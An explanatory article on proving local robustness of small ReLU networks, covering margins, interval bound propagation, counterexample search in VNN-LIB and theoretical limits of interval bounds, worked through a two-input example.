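# Proving a small ReLU network robust over an input box by bounding an output difference

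## What does it mean to prove a small network robust over a box of inputs?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematical properties of what a trained neural network computes. A typical claim covers a whole region of inputs, such as every image that differs from one photograph by at most a slight change in each pixel. The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to the input don't change the network's answer. Much of the interest comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that have been altered very slightly and that the network then misclassifies. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, mentions that a little vandalism on a stop sign can make a self-driving car miss it.

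Robustness also has the advantage that we can state it mathematically. The claim that a network's answer stays the same everywhere near a given picture concerns a function and a set of inputs, and it is either true or false. By contrast, as Albarghouthi points out, there is no hope of proving that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat.

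### Scores, boxes and margins

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction through a chain of layers, from input to output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds up the products, and adds another constant called its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, written z. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron then outputs max(0, z), which leaves a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), writes the pre-activations of a whole layer as Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, the matrix W holds one row of weights per neuron, and the vector b holds the biases. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as fixed.

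The max makes the problem hard. Without it, the layers would combine into a single linear formula, whose smallest value over a box of inputs is easy to compute.

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its robustness is defined over a set of inputs, here a box in which each coordinate ranges independently over its own interval. Usually the box is centred on a given input and extends the same distance r, called its radius, in both directions along every coordinate. The network is locally robust on the box if the right class scores higher than every other class at every point in the box. This robustness is only local, since a network can be robust around one photograph and fragile around another.

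With two classes, the condition depends only on the margin m, which is the score of the class the network should choose minus the score of the other class. The network is robust on the box exactly when m is positive everywhere in the box, or equivalently when its minimum there is positive.

### An example small enough to solve by hand

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, illustrate their method on a network with two inputs and two ReLUs. Its weight matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and its bias vector is (0, 2.5). Written out, the pre-activations are

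z1 = x1 − x2

z2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5

and the scores are y1 = max(0, z1) and y2 = max(0, z2). The box has its centre at (0, 0) and radius 1, so x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1]. The second class should win, which makes the margin m = y2 − y1 and the property m > 0. At the centre, y1 is 0 and y2 is 2.5, so the prediction there is right with room to spare. The corners look like this:

| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | y1 | y2 | m = y2 − y1 |
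|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

All four margins are positive, but the box contains infinitely many other points. We can cover them by working out what each ReLU does across the whole box. The sum x1 + x2 is at least −2 on the box, so z2 is at least 0.5 and the second ReLU leaves it unchanged, giving y2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5. The first neuron can be active or inactive, because x1 − x2 ranges from −2 to 2. It switches along the diagonal x1 = x2, so we treat the two sides of the diagonal separately.

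Where x1 ≥ x2, the first ReLU outputs x1 − x2, and

m = (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 + 2.5.

The x1 terms cancel. What remains is smallest at x2 = −1, where it equals 0.5, and the margin has that value along the whole bottom edge of the box. (The cancellation is easy to overlook and turns out to matter a great deal: a method that keeps only a separate range for each score loses it.)

Where x1 < x2, the first ReLU outputs 0, and m = x1 + x2 + 2.5. Both coordinates are at least −1, so m is again at least 0.5, with the lowest values next to the corner (−1, −1). The minimum margin over the box is therefore exactly 0.5, so the property is true.

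The same reasoning works for a box of any radius r around the same centre. A ReLU never outputs less than its pre-activation, so y2 ≥ x1 + x2 + 2.5. Where x1 ≥ x2, the margin is then at least 2·x2 + 2.5, which is at least 2.5 − 2r. Where x1 < x2, it is at least x1 + x2 + 2.5, which is also at least 2.5 − 2r. The corner (r, −r) attains this value, with y1 = 2r and y2 = 2.5. So the minimum margin is 2.5 − 2r, and the property holds exactly when r is below 1.25. At r = 1.25 the two scores tie at that corner. At r = 1.5 the point (1.5, −1.5) has scores 3 and 2.5, so the network picks the wrong class.

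### Why passing tests is not a proof

Computing the network's margin at one point of the box gives an upper bound on the minimum margin over the box. In the running example, testing the centre shows that the minimum is at most 2.5, but it could still be 0.5 or −40. Testing more points can lower this upper bound, but no number of tests gives a lower bound on the margin.

In this example the corner tests happen to find the true minimum, but they don't prove that it is the minimum, because in general the lowest point need not be a corner. For instance, a network with one input x in [−1, 1] can use two ReLUs to compute the margin |x − 0.3| − 0.1. This margin is positive at both ends of the interval and at the centre, but negative everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

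With one input, a fine grid of test points would soon expose the failure, but grids become impractical as the number of inputs grows. The safeNLP benchmark, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), uses networks of nearly the same shape as the running example, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two output scores. Each input is a sentence represented by 30 numbers, and a box encloses the rewordings of one sentence. Such a box has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, and a grid would also need points in its interior.

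An attack is a more targeted test. Common attacks start at a point in the box, compute the direction in which the margin falls fastest, take a step that way, and repeat, returning to the box whenever a step leaves it. If an attack reaches a point with a margin of zero or less, that point is a counterexample, and the network is not robust over the box. If the attack finds no such point, at best it lowers the upper bound on the minimum margin over the box.

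An attack can find an adversarial example without finding the nearest one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the gap on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For ten images and nine wrong labels each, they used a strong attack to find a nearby image that the network would give the wrong label, then used a verifier to search for the nearest such image. Where the verifier finished, the attack came on average within about 12 percent of the true distance, measured by the largest change to any pixel. But in many instances the nearest adversarial example was 30 or 40 percent closer than the one the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues explain that the attack follows the slope downhill to a local minimum, which may not be the lowest one.

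Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test with *SoundnessBench*, which they built from networks with known flaws. They trained each network to misclassify certain points chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. They then ran a strong attack from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, added a second suite of attacks, and discarded every planted counterexample for which these attacks succeeded. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 networks, each with at most 75 inputs. A tester relying on these attacks would have wrongly called the network robust in all 206 cases. Because the flaws were planted, the number does not show how often ordinary training produces them. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives some evidence on networks without planted flaws. Its exact verifier found more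 adversarial examples in image classifiers than a strong gradient-based attack did.

A proof needs a number L and an argument that m ≥ L at every point of the box. If L is positive, the network is robust on the box. L does not have to be the true minimum, which usually takes too much computation to find. In the running example, Yang and colleagues complete their proof with a bound of 0.25, half the true minimum.

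### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a box and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. As it runs, it keeps a lower bound L on the minimum margin and an upper bound U from the points it has tried. If L > 0, the property is proved. If U ≤ 0, one of those points is a counterexample and the property is refuted. If L ≤ 0 < U, the answer is still unknown. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) encodes these three outcomes as 1, −1 and 0.

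A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property in its class. Neither property is much use alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but proves nothing. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, consider an attack that returns "true" whenever it fails to find a counterexample. This attack is complete under their definition, which requires only that a verifier return "true" for every true property, but it is unsound and would miss all 206 of the planted flaws.

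Soundness needs closer attention because a wrong proof is much harder to notice than a wrong refutation. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a claim of "proved" has no such test, so one has to trust the method and the code behind it. The rules of the verification competition reflect this. Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns 0, and an incorrect result loses 150, as many points as fifteen correct answers earn.

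A verifier can give wrong results even when its underlying mathematics is sound. Zhou and colleagues ran several well-known verifiers on their planted counterexamples, and three reported some of the false properties as proved. In two of the three, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the cause was a wrong assumption in a shared library about how one type of layer moves across an image. The developers have since fixed it.

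An unknown result does not show that the network lacks robustness. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 9* (2024), a proof of this kind can fail either because the property is false or because the verifier's approximation is too coarse to show that it is true. A complete verifier can also return an unknown result if it runs out of time, so with a time limit it behaves like an incomplete one, as Tjeng and colleagues note. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions open after 1,000 seconds each on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. Some of those properties may be true and others false, since the verifiers also mostly failed to refute the properties with planted flaws.

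In the running example, the network is robust on the whole box, since the true minimum of the output difference is 0.5. The first method that Yang and colleagues apply to it gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is too loose to show whether the network is robust.

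## How does a safety property become a lower bound on one linear expression?

The margin y2 − y1 is a linear expression in the network's outputs, meaning a sum of fixed multiples of the outputs plus a constant. Many other requirements have the same shape. If f(x) stands for the list of outputs at input x, the general task is to prove that

c·f(x) + d > 0 for every x in the box.

Here c holds one coefficient per output, c·f(x) is the sum of each output times its coefficient, and d is a constant. In the running example, c = (−1, 1) and d = 0.

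Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) put every property they study in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* into a form like this. To prove c·f(x) > b, they add a final layer with a single neuron whose weights are c and whose bias is −b. The property is true if that neuron's minimum over the box is positive. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) sets up its problem the same way. With this setup, a verifier needs only one procedure, which computes a lower bound on a single number.

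Rewriting the safety property as a lower bound doesn't make the problem easier, as Bunel and colleagues point out. The remaining ReLUs make it NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that stays manageable as networks grow.

### A property of a collision-avoidance system

This form also covers claims unrelated to image noise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

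One of their properties concerns a slow aircraft far away. Suppose that the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Then the score for "clear of conflict" should be at most 1,500. The coefficient of that score is −1, the other four coefficients are 0, and d = 1,500, so the expression to bound is

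1,500 − (score for "clear of conflict").

The property allows a score of exactly 1,500, so a minimum of zero is enough here. The conditions on distance and speed define a box that is larger than a small neighbourhood of one input, because the other aircraft may be in any direction and on any heading. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks, in a total of about 110 hours of computation, and ran out of time on the other four.

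### One margin for each rival class

With K classes, the correct class's output must exceed each of the other K − 1 outputs, so there are K − 1 margins to bound. Each margin has its own vector c, with 1 for the correct class, −1 for the class it is compared with and 0 everywhere else. If there are three classes and class 1 is correct, the two vectors are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). A classifier of the ten digits has nine such vectors for each correct class.

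We can treat each rival separately and still get the exact smallest margin. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, write robustness as a minimum of the margin over all inputs and all rivals. We can take these two minimums in either order, so the smallest margin overall is the smallest of the K − 1 separate minimums, even if different rivals come closest at different points of the box.

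The K − 1 problems share most of their work, because the bounds on the hidden neurons depend on the network and the box but not on the rival. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, therefore analyse the hidden layers once and then add one subtraction per rival at the end. If all the resulting lower bounds are positive, the network is robust on the box. Otherwise, the question stays open only for the rivals whose bounds are not positive.

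### Subtract first, then bound

A verifier could instead compute a range for each score and compare the ranges. This is often much worse, and Singh and colleagues give a small example that shows why. Their network has two inputs, each in [−1, 1], and two hidden layers of two ReLUs. The outputs of the last hidden layer are x9, which lies between 0 and 3, and x10, which lies between 0 and 2. The two scores are

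x11 = x9 + x10 + 1

x12 = x10

and the first class should win, so the property is x11 − x12 > 0.

Taken separately, x11 is at least 1 and x12 is at most 2, so x11 − x12 is at least 1 − 2 = −1, which is too low to prove the property. These separate bounds can't be tightened, because the input (−1, 0) gives x11 = 1 and the input (1, 1) gives x12 = 2. But no single input reaches both bounds, since x11 = 1 requires x10 = 0 and x12 = 2 requires x10 = 2.

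If we subtract before bounding, x10 cancels:

x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1.

x9 is the output of a ReLU, so it is never negative and the difference is at least 1. The input (−1, 0) gives exactly 1, so this bound is the true minimum. Singh and colleagues get the same bound by introducing a new variable for the difference and bounding it by back-substitution. This method replaces each neuron with linear bounds in earlier neurons until only the inputs remain.

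*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that a classifier is robust on a box if and only if the tightest possible bounds on the margins all have the right sign. As the example shows, even the tightest possible bounds on the scores can fail to prove that a robust classifier is robust.

The same trick works for any network whose last layer is linear. Let h be the outputs of the last hidden layer, so that the scores are Wh + b. Then

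c·(Wh + b) + d = (Wᵀc)·h + (c·b + d),

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is again a linear expression, now in the hidden neurons, with coefficients c′ = Wᵀc and constant d′ = c·b + d. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use this step to get tighter bounds while training networks. (Their signs are the other way round: they subtract the right score from the rival's and show that the result is never positive.) In the example from Singh and colleagues, W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), b = (1, 0), c = (1, −1) and d = 0. This gives c′ = (1, 0) and d′ = 1, which is the expression x9 + 1 again.

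If we know only each hidden neuron's range, we can calculate how much merging the scores improves the lower bound. Suppose a neuron has weight a in the right score and a′ in the rival score. If a and a′ have the same sign, bounding the scores separately lowers the bound by the smaller of |a| and |a′|, times the width of the neuron's range. If the signs differ or either weight is zero, nothing is lost. In the example, x10 has weight 1 in both scores and a range of width 2, so the loss is 2, which is the gap between −1 and 1.

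This doesn't help in the running example. The scores y1 and y2 are ReLU outputs, so there is no later linear layer to merge the subtraction into, and no hidden neuron contributes to both scores. The expression remains y2 − y1. Both scores depend on x1 and x2, but only inside the ReLUs, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't cancel these shared inputs.

### Looking for a counterexample

Another way to state the problem is to assume that the property is false and look for a contradiction. The negation of "m > 0 at every point of the box" is "m ≤ 0 at some point of the box". In the running example, a counterexample would be a point of the box where y2 ≤ y1.

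We can show by hand that there is no such point. On the box y2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5 ≥ 0.5, as before. At a counterexample y1 would then be at least 0.5 as well, which is possible only if the first ReLU is active and y1 = x1 − x2. Substituting both formulas into y2 ≤ y1 gives

x1 + x2 + 2.5 ≤ x1 − x2,

and so x2 ≤ −1.25. But x2 is at least −1 in the box. No counterexample exists, and the property is true.

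The two formulations always agree, because the margin is continuous and the box includes its edges, so some point of the box attains the minimum. Minimising gives slightly more information, since a positive minimum also shows by how much the property holds. Searching, on the other hand, lets us use the assumption y2 ≤ y1 in our reasoning. In the argument above, this assumption ruled out an inactive first ReLU, and Yang and colleagues use it to tighten their bounds.

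Verification tools read their problems in this negated form. The standard file format is VNN-LIB, and version 2.0 came out in 2026. A VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like, while a separate file holds the network. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the running example looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
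(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Indices start at zero, so Y[0] is y1 and Y[1] is y2. The first two assertions define the box, and the third is the negated property. The word "real" allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. "Unsatisfiable" therefore means that the property holds. It is easy to assert the property itself by mistake. If the last line were y2 > y1, the centre of the box would satisfy the query, but this would not show whether the property holds in the rest of the box.

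With more than two classes, the negation changes an "and" into an "or". Robustness means that the right class beats rival 1 and rival 2 and all the others, so a counterexample is an input where at least one rival ties with it or beats it. For three classes with class 1 right, the last line becomes:

```
(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])))
```

Ladner and colleagues explain that the rules of the verification competition require this encoding. A verifier can check each alternative separately, and the property holds if none of them is possible. These are the same K − 1 problems as before.

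Version 1.0 of the format did not formally define its syntax, so each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files. It also did not formally define what a query means. Roy and colleagues point out that without that definition, nobody can prove that a verifier answers its queries correctly.

### Properties that don't fit

Some requirements allow either of two outputs. For example, one ACAS Xu property says that when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". Katz and colleagues found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

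To see why such a property needs more than one linear expression, take a network with three classes and require that class 1 or class 2 always beats class 3. At each input at least one of the margins y1 − y3 and y2 − y3 must be positive, but which one it is may change from input to input. What we have to bound is the larger of the two. Suppose that there is one input x in [−1, 1] and that the scores are

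y1 = 1 − 3·max(0, x)

y2 = 1 − 3·max(0, −x)

y3 = 0.

Class 1 scores 1 whenever x ≤ 0, and class 2 scores 1 whenever x ≥ 0, so the larger of the two margins is always 1 and the property is true. But each margin alone drops to −2 at one end of the interval.

No weighted average of the two margins can prove the property here. A positive average would be enough, because it means that at least one margin is positive. With weight w on the first margin and 1 − w on the second, the average is 1 − 3w at x = 1 and 3w − 2 at x = −1. Both are positive only if w is below 1/3 and above 2/3, which is impossible.

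When a property requires that y1 > y3 or y2 > y3, Bunel and colleagues make the maximum of the two margins, p = y1 − y3 and q = y2 − y3, part of the network. Since max(p, q) = q + max(0, p − q), one extra ReLU is enough, and the enlarged network again has a single output whose minimum should be positive. A search for a counterexample doesn't need this step, because a counterexample has to satisfy both y1 ≤ y3 and y2 ≤ y3, which are two assertions in one query.

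The input conditions can also contain an either/or. Another ACAS Xu property allows the other aircraft to be on the left or on the right but not straight ahead. This gives two separate input boxes, and we can prove the property on each. More generally, one high-level specification may require several queries, as *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) notes.

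Properties that compare two runs of a network are harder. Unlike local robustness, global robustness requires any two nearby inputs in a large region to produce similar outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar readings of the surroundings shouldn't lead to drastically different control actions. Monotonicity, which requires that raising a certain input never lowers the output, also compares two runs.

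Global robustness compares the network's outputs on two nearby inputs, so no expression in the outputs of a single run can state it. The usual solution is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. If p and p′ are the outputs of the two copies and they may differ by at most ε, the property becomes two linear conditions, ε − (p − p′) ≥ 0 and ε + (p − p′) ≥ 0. Each condition is a lower bound on a linear expression in the outputs, but the inputs no longer form a box, because the second input has to stay close to the first. There are also twice as many ReLUs, and the input region is usually much larger than the neighbourhood of one input. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

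Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge the copies into one model beforehand. Version 2.0 lets them declare two networks equal, which, according to Roy and colleagues, allows a verifier to reuse one copy's bounds for the other.

Subtracting before bounding matters even more with two copies. Take two inputs in the running example's box that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The pre-activation z1 = x1 − x2 ranges from −2 to 2 in both runs, so bounding each run separately shows only that the two values of z1 differ by at most 4. If we subtract first, the change in z1 is the change in x1 minus the change in x2, which is at most 0.2 in size. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so y1 also changes by at most 0.2. Fukuda and colleagues' verifier keeps a range for the difference between the two runs at every neuron, and when the final bound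 is too loose, it splits the problem into cases by the sign of one of these differences.

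## Why can separate bounds on each neuron fail to prove a true property?

The simplest way to bound the margin is to compute lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, from the input box to the scores. This method, interval bound propagation, is sound and very fast. In the running example, however, it shows only that the margin is at least −1.5, although the true minimum is 0.5.

### Two rules

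Take a neuron with pre-activation z, and suppose that each of its inputs x_j lies between l_j and u_j. A term w_j·x_j with a positive weight is smallest at x_j = l_j, and one with a negative weight is smallest at x_j = u_j. So we split the weights by sign:

lower bound on z = (sum of w_j·l_j over positive weights) + (sum of w_j·u_j over negative weights) + bias.

Swapping l_j and u_j gives the upper bound. ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so a pre-activation in [l, u] gives an output in [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

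We can also describe each range by its centre and half-width. A linear layer then turns the centres c into Wc + b and the half-widths ρ into |W|ρ, where W is the weight matrix and |W| contains the absolute values of its entries. Bounding a network over a box therefore takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The arithmetic is old, and Albarghouthi describes it as a standard tool in the natural sciences for tracking how measurement errors add up.

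In the running example the rules give:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| z1 = x1 − x2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| z2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5 | −1 − 1 + 2.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| y1 = max(0, z1) | 0 | 2 |
| y2 = max(0, z2) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| m = y2 − y1 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 |

The lower bound on m is negative, so the answer is "unknown".

### Exact ranges, loose bound

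The ranges of y1 and y2 are both exact, so neither can be tightened. The value y1 = 2 occurs at the corner (1, −1), and y2 = 0.5 occurs at (−1, −1).

As in the example from Singh and colleagues, no single input gives both values. Each occurs only at its own corner, and the margin is 0.5 at both corners. (The margin's upper bound of 4.5 is exact, because the corner (1, 1) does give y2 = 4.5 and y1 = 0 together.)

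The pairs (y1, y2) that can occur fill a triangle with corners (0, 0.5), (0, 4.5) and (2, 2.5). If y1 has a positive value s, then x1 − x2 = s, and within the box x1 + x2 can only lie between s − 2 and 2 − s, so y2 lies between 0.5 + s and 4.5 − s. If y1 = 0, y2 can be anything from 0.5 to 4.5. The two separate ranges describe a rectangle with twice the triangle's area, and the extra half includes the point (2, 0.5), where the margin would be −1.5. Along the lower edge of the triangle, y2 = y1 + 0.5, so the margin is 0.5.

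Albarghouthi calls intervals "non-relational" because they don't record how one value depends on another. In the extreme case, x − x is always 0 for x in [0, 1], but the interval rules give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. A similar error occurs in the running example, where the lower bound on y2 uses x1 = −1 and the upper bound on y1 uses x1 = 1. This mismatch accounts for the whole 2-unit gap between 0.5 and −1.5. The linear bounds used in back-substitution keep part of this dependence, so Yang and colleagues get −0.5 instead of −1.5.

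For a box of radius r, y1 is at most 2r and, as long as r is at most 1.25, y2 is at least 2.5 − 2r. The interval lower bound on y2 − y1 is therefore 2.5 − 4r, while the true minimum is 2.5 − 2r. The property is true for r below 1.25, but the interval bound proves it only for r below 0.625. The gap of 2r shrinks with the box, so cutting the box into narrow slabs can allow the method to prove the property.

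### In deeper networks the ranges themselves become loose

The ranges of z1 and z2 are exact because the inputs vary independently, but the outputs of a hidden layer generally don't. Suppose the running example had another layer, with a ReLU whose pre-activation is y2 − y1. The true range of this pre-activation is [0.5, 4.5], so the neuron would always be active. The interval rules would give the range [−1.5, 4.5] and count the neuron as unstable, and every later layer would start from that wider range.

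*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, again with two inputs in [−1, 1]. The interval rules give a neuron in the second layer an upper bound of 6. It could reach 6 only if two earlier neurons both had the value 2, but one has that value only when x2 = 1 and the other only when x2 = −1.

The precision lost at each layer can determine whether a proof succeeds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* gives an example in which the true minimum margin is 0.3 but the interval bound is −0.6. The exact range of each score would have been enough for a proof in that example, but it is not enough in the running example.

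Leaving out the ReLUs makes it easier to see how quickly the ranges widen. Two linear layers W1 and W2 then combine into the single matrix W2W1, so the exact half-widths are |W2W1|ρ. The interval rules give |W2||W1|ρ because they remove the minus signs before multiplying, so terms can't cancel. For example, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 + 2.5 has half-width 2 on the box, but adding the separate half-widths of z1 and z2 gives 4.

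*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* calculates how much interval bounds overestimate the output range, on average, for untrained linear networks with random weights. With two layers and 500 hidden neurons, the exact range is about 5.6 percent as wide as the interval range. This ratio shrinks exponentially with depth. With six layers and at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, it is at most 0.056³, so the interval range is more than 5,000 times as wide as the exact range. ReLU networks showed the same exponential trend in the paper's experiments.

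### Would a different network avoid the problem?

So far the network has been fixed, but a different network might classify the same inputs correctly and have tighter interval bounds. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves, using only three data points, that there is a limit to how much changing the network can help.

The points lie on a line. The network has a single output, which should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so boxes of any radius below 1 around them do not overlap, and a robust network could have the right sign on all three. One such network is

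f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which equals 1 − |x|. Mirman and colleagues prove that no feedforward ReLU network, whatever its depth or shape, allows interval bounds to confirm the right signs for every radius below 1.

For the network f on the box [−ε, ε], each ReLU has the range [0, ε], so the interval lower bound on f is 1 − 2ε. This bound is positive only for ε below 0.5. The true minimum is higher, 1 − ε, because the two ReLUs can't both output ε at the same input. As in the running example, intervals prove the property only up to half the true radius. With other networks, intervals can prove it beyond half the true radius, but never for every radius below 1.

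The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that intervals confirm the right signs for every radius below 1. Then the output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right of it, so by continuity it is 0 at −1 and, by the same argument, at 1. Mirman and colleagues then use a more general theorem. In one dimension, it implies that if a ReLU network has the same output at two different inputs, then some interval strictly between them has a computed range that contains this output. So there is an interval [a, b], with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, whose computed range contains 0. This interval fits inside [−ε, ε] for some ε below 1. Enlarging a box never narrows its computed range, so the range for [−ε, ε] also contains 0, and intervals can't confirm that the output is positive there.

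The general theorem follows by building the network from elementary operations, such as copying, scaling, adding and applying a ReLU, and checking each one. The network f illustrates the case of addition. Its inputs −1 and 1 produce the hidden outputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have the same sum as their midpoint (0.5, 0.5). No input produces this midpoint, but it belongs to the rectangle of hidden values that the interval rules compute for [−0.5, 0.5]. So the computed output range for [−0.5, 0.5] already contains 0.

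The argument depends on the activation function. If a neuron could compute |x| directly, its range on [−ε, ε] would be exactly [0, ε], and interval bounds would prove robustness at every radius below 1 for the same function. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to activations that fall and then rise, as |x| does. The theorem also applies only to interval proofs. The paper shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can always be robust up to the limit on such one-dimensional data, as f is here.

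Their other main result covers networks with one hidden layer and holds even at a single fixed radius. The data points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the output must alternate between −1 and 1. For any radius α up to 1, intervals can't prove the right signs once there are 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. That is nine points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1. The output has to rise and fall between neighbouring points, and every bend needs a ReLU. Once a ReLU becomes active, it stays active to one end of the line. In the true output, the slopes of these active ReLUs largely cancel, but the interval rules add up the sizes of the slopes, so with enough points the computed range near one end becomes wide enough to contain 0.

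### A theorem in the other direction

Two years earlier, *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) had proved a seemingly opposite result. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function so that, on every box in the region, the network's interval bounds are within δ of the function's exact minimum and maximum.

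The construction cuts the function's values into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each slice. Each network clips its output to the thickness of its slice, so the interval error on a slice can't exceed that thickness. Only about four slices add to the error on any one box, so the total error stays small.

Clipping works on the running example too. Replace the margin m by

max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5.

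Since m is never below 0.5 on the box, this changes no value there, but it raises the interval bound from −1.5 to 0.5. The new bound proves nothing about the original network unless we already know that m ≥ 0.5 on the box. Two networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds, and a verifier has to bound the network it is given.

The two theorems are compatible. For the three data points, Baader and colleagues' result gives a network that intervals can prove robust at radius 0.99, and another for 0.999. Mirman and colleagues rule out a single network that works for every radius below 1. They present their results as explaining why provably robust networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. That claim seems too strong for the three-point theorem, since image benchmarks fix a radius in advance. The one-layer theorem holds at a fixed radius, but the networks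 in those benchmarks are deeper.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the positive result to other activation functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that the tolerance δ can't always be zero, because no finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has bounds that are always exact, even when each ReLU is described more tightly than by an interval. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact interval bounds are possible for networks that compute with rounded numbers. The continuity argument doesn't apply to these networks because they have only finitely many possible inputs, so their output can jump from negative to positive without passing through 0.

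All the positive results show only that a suitable network exists. Baader and colleagues say they offer no training method, and the network in their proof may be enormous.

### Training a network for interval bounds

In practice, people look for such networks by training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Gowal and colleagues compute the loss from interval bounds on the margins over a box around each example, instead of from the margins at the example itself. De Palma and colleagues explain that this gives an upper bound on the worst loss in the box. The box's radius starts at 0 and grows gradually to keep training stable.

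In the running example, raising the second neuron's bias from 2.5 to 4.1 makes y2 at least 2.1 on the box. Since y1 is still at most 2, the interval bound is 0.1, which proves the property. But at the point (1.5, −1.5), outside the box, the scores change from 3 and 2.5 to 3 and 4.1, so the network now chooses class 2 instead of class 1. If class 1 was right, the change that made the proof easier also made the network misclassify this point.

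Real training changes all the weights, and *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* shows that keeping interval bounds exact restricts their signs. For two linear layers, the bounds are exact on every box only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. In the running example, both paths from x2 to the margin have weight 1, but the paths from x1 have weights −1 and 1, so the condition fails. In a dense network with d inputs and d outputs, the condition allows at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix to be chosen freely, which severely restricts what the network can learn.

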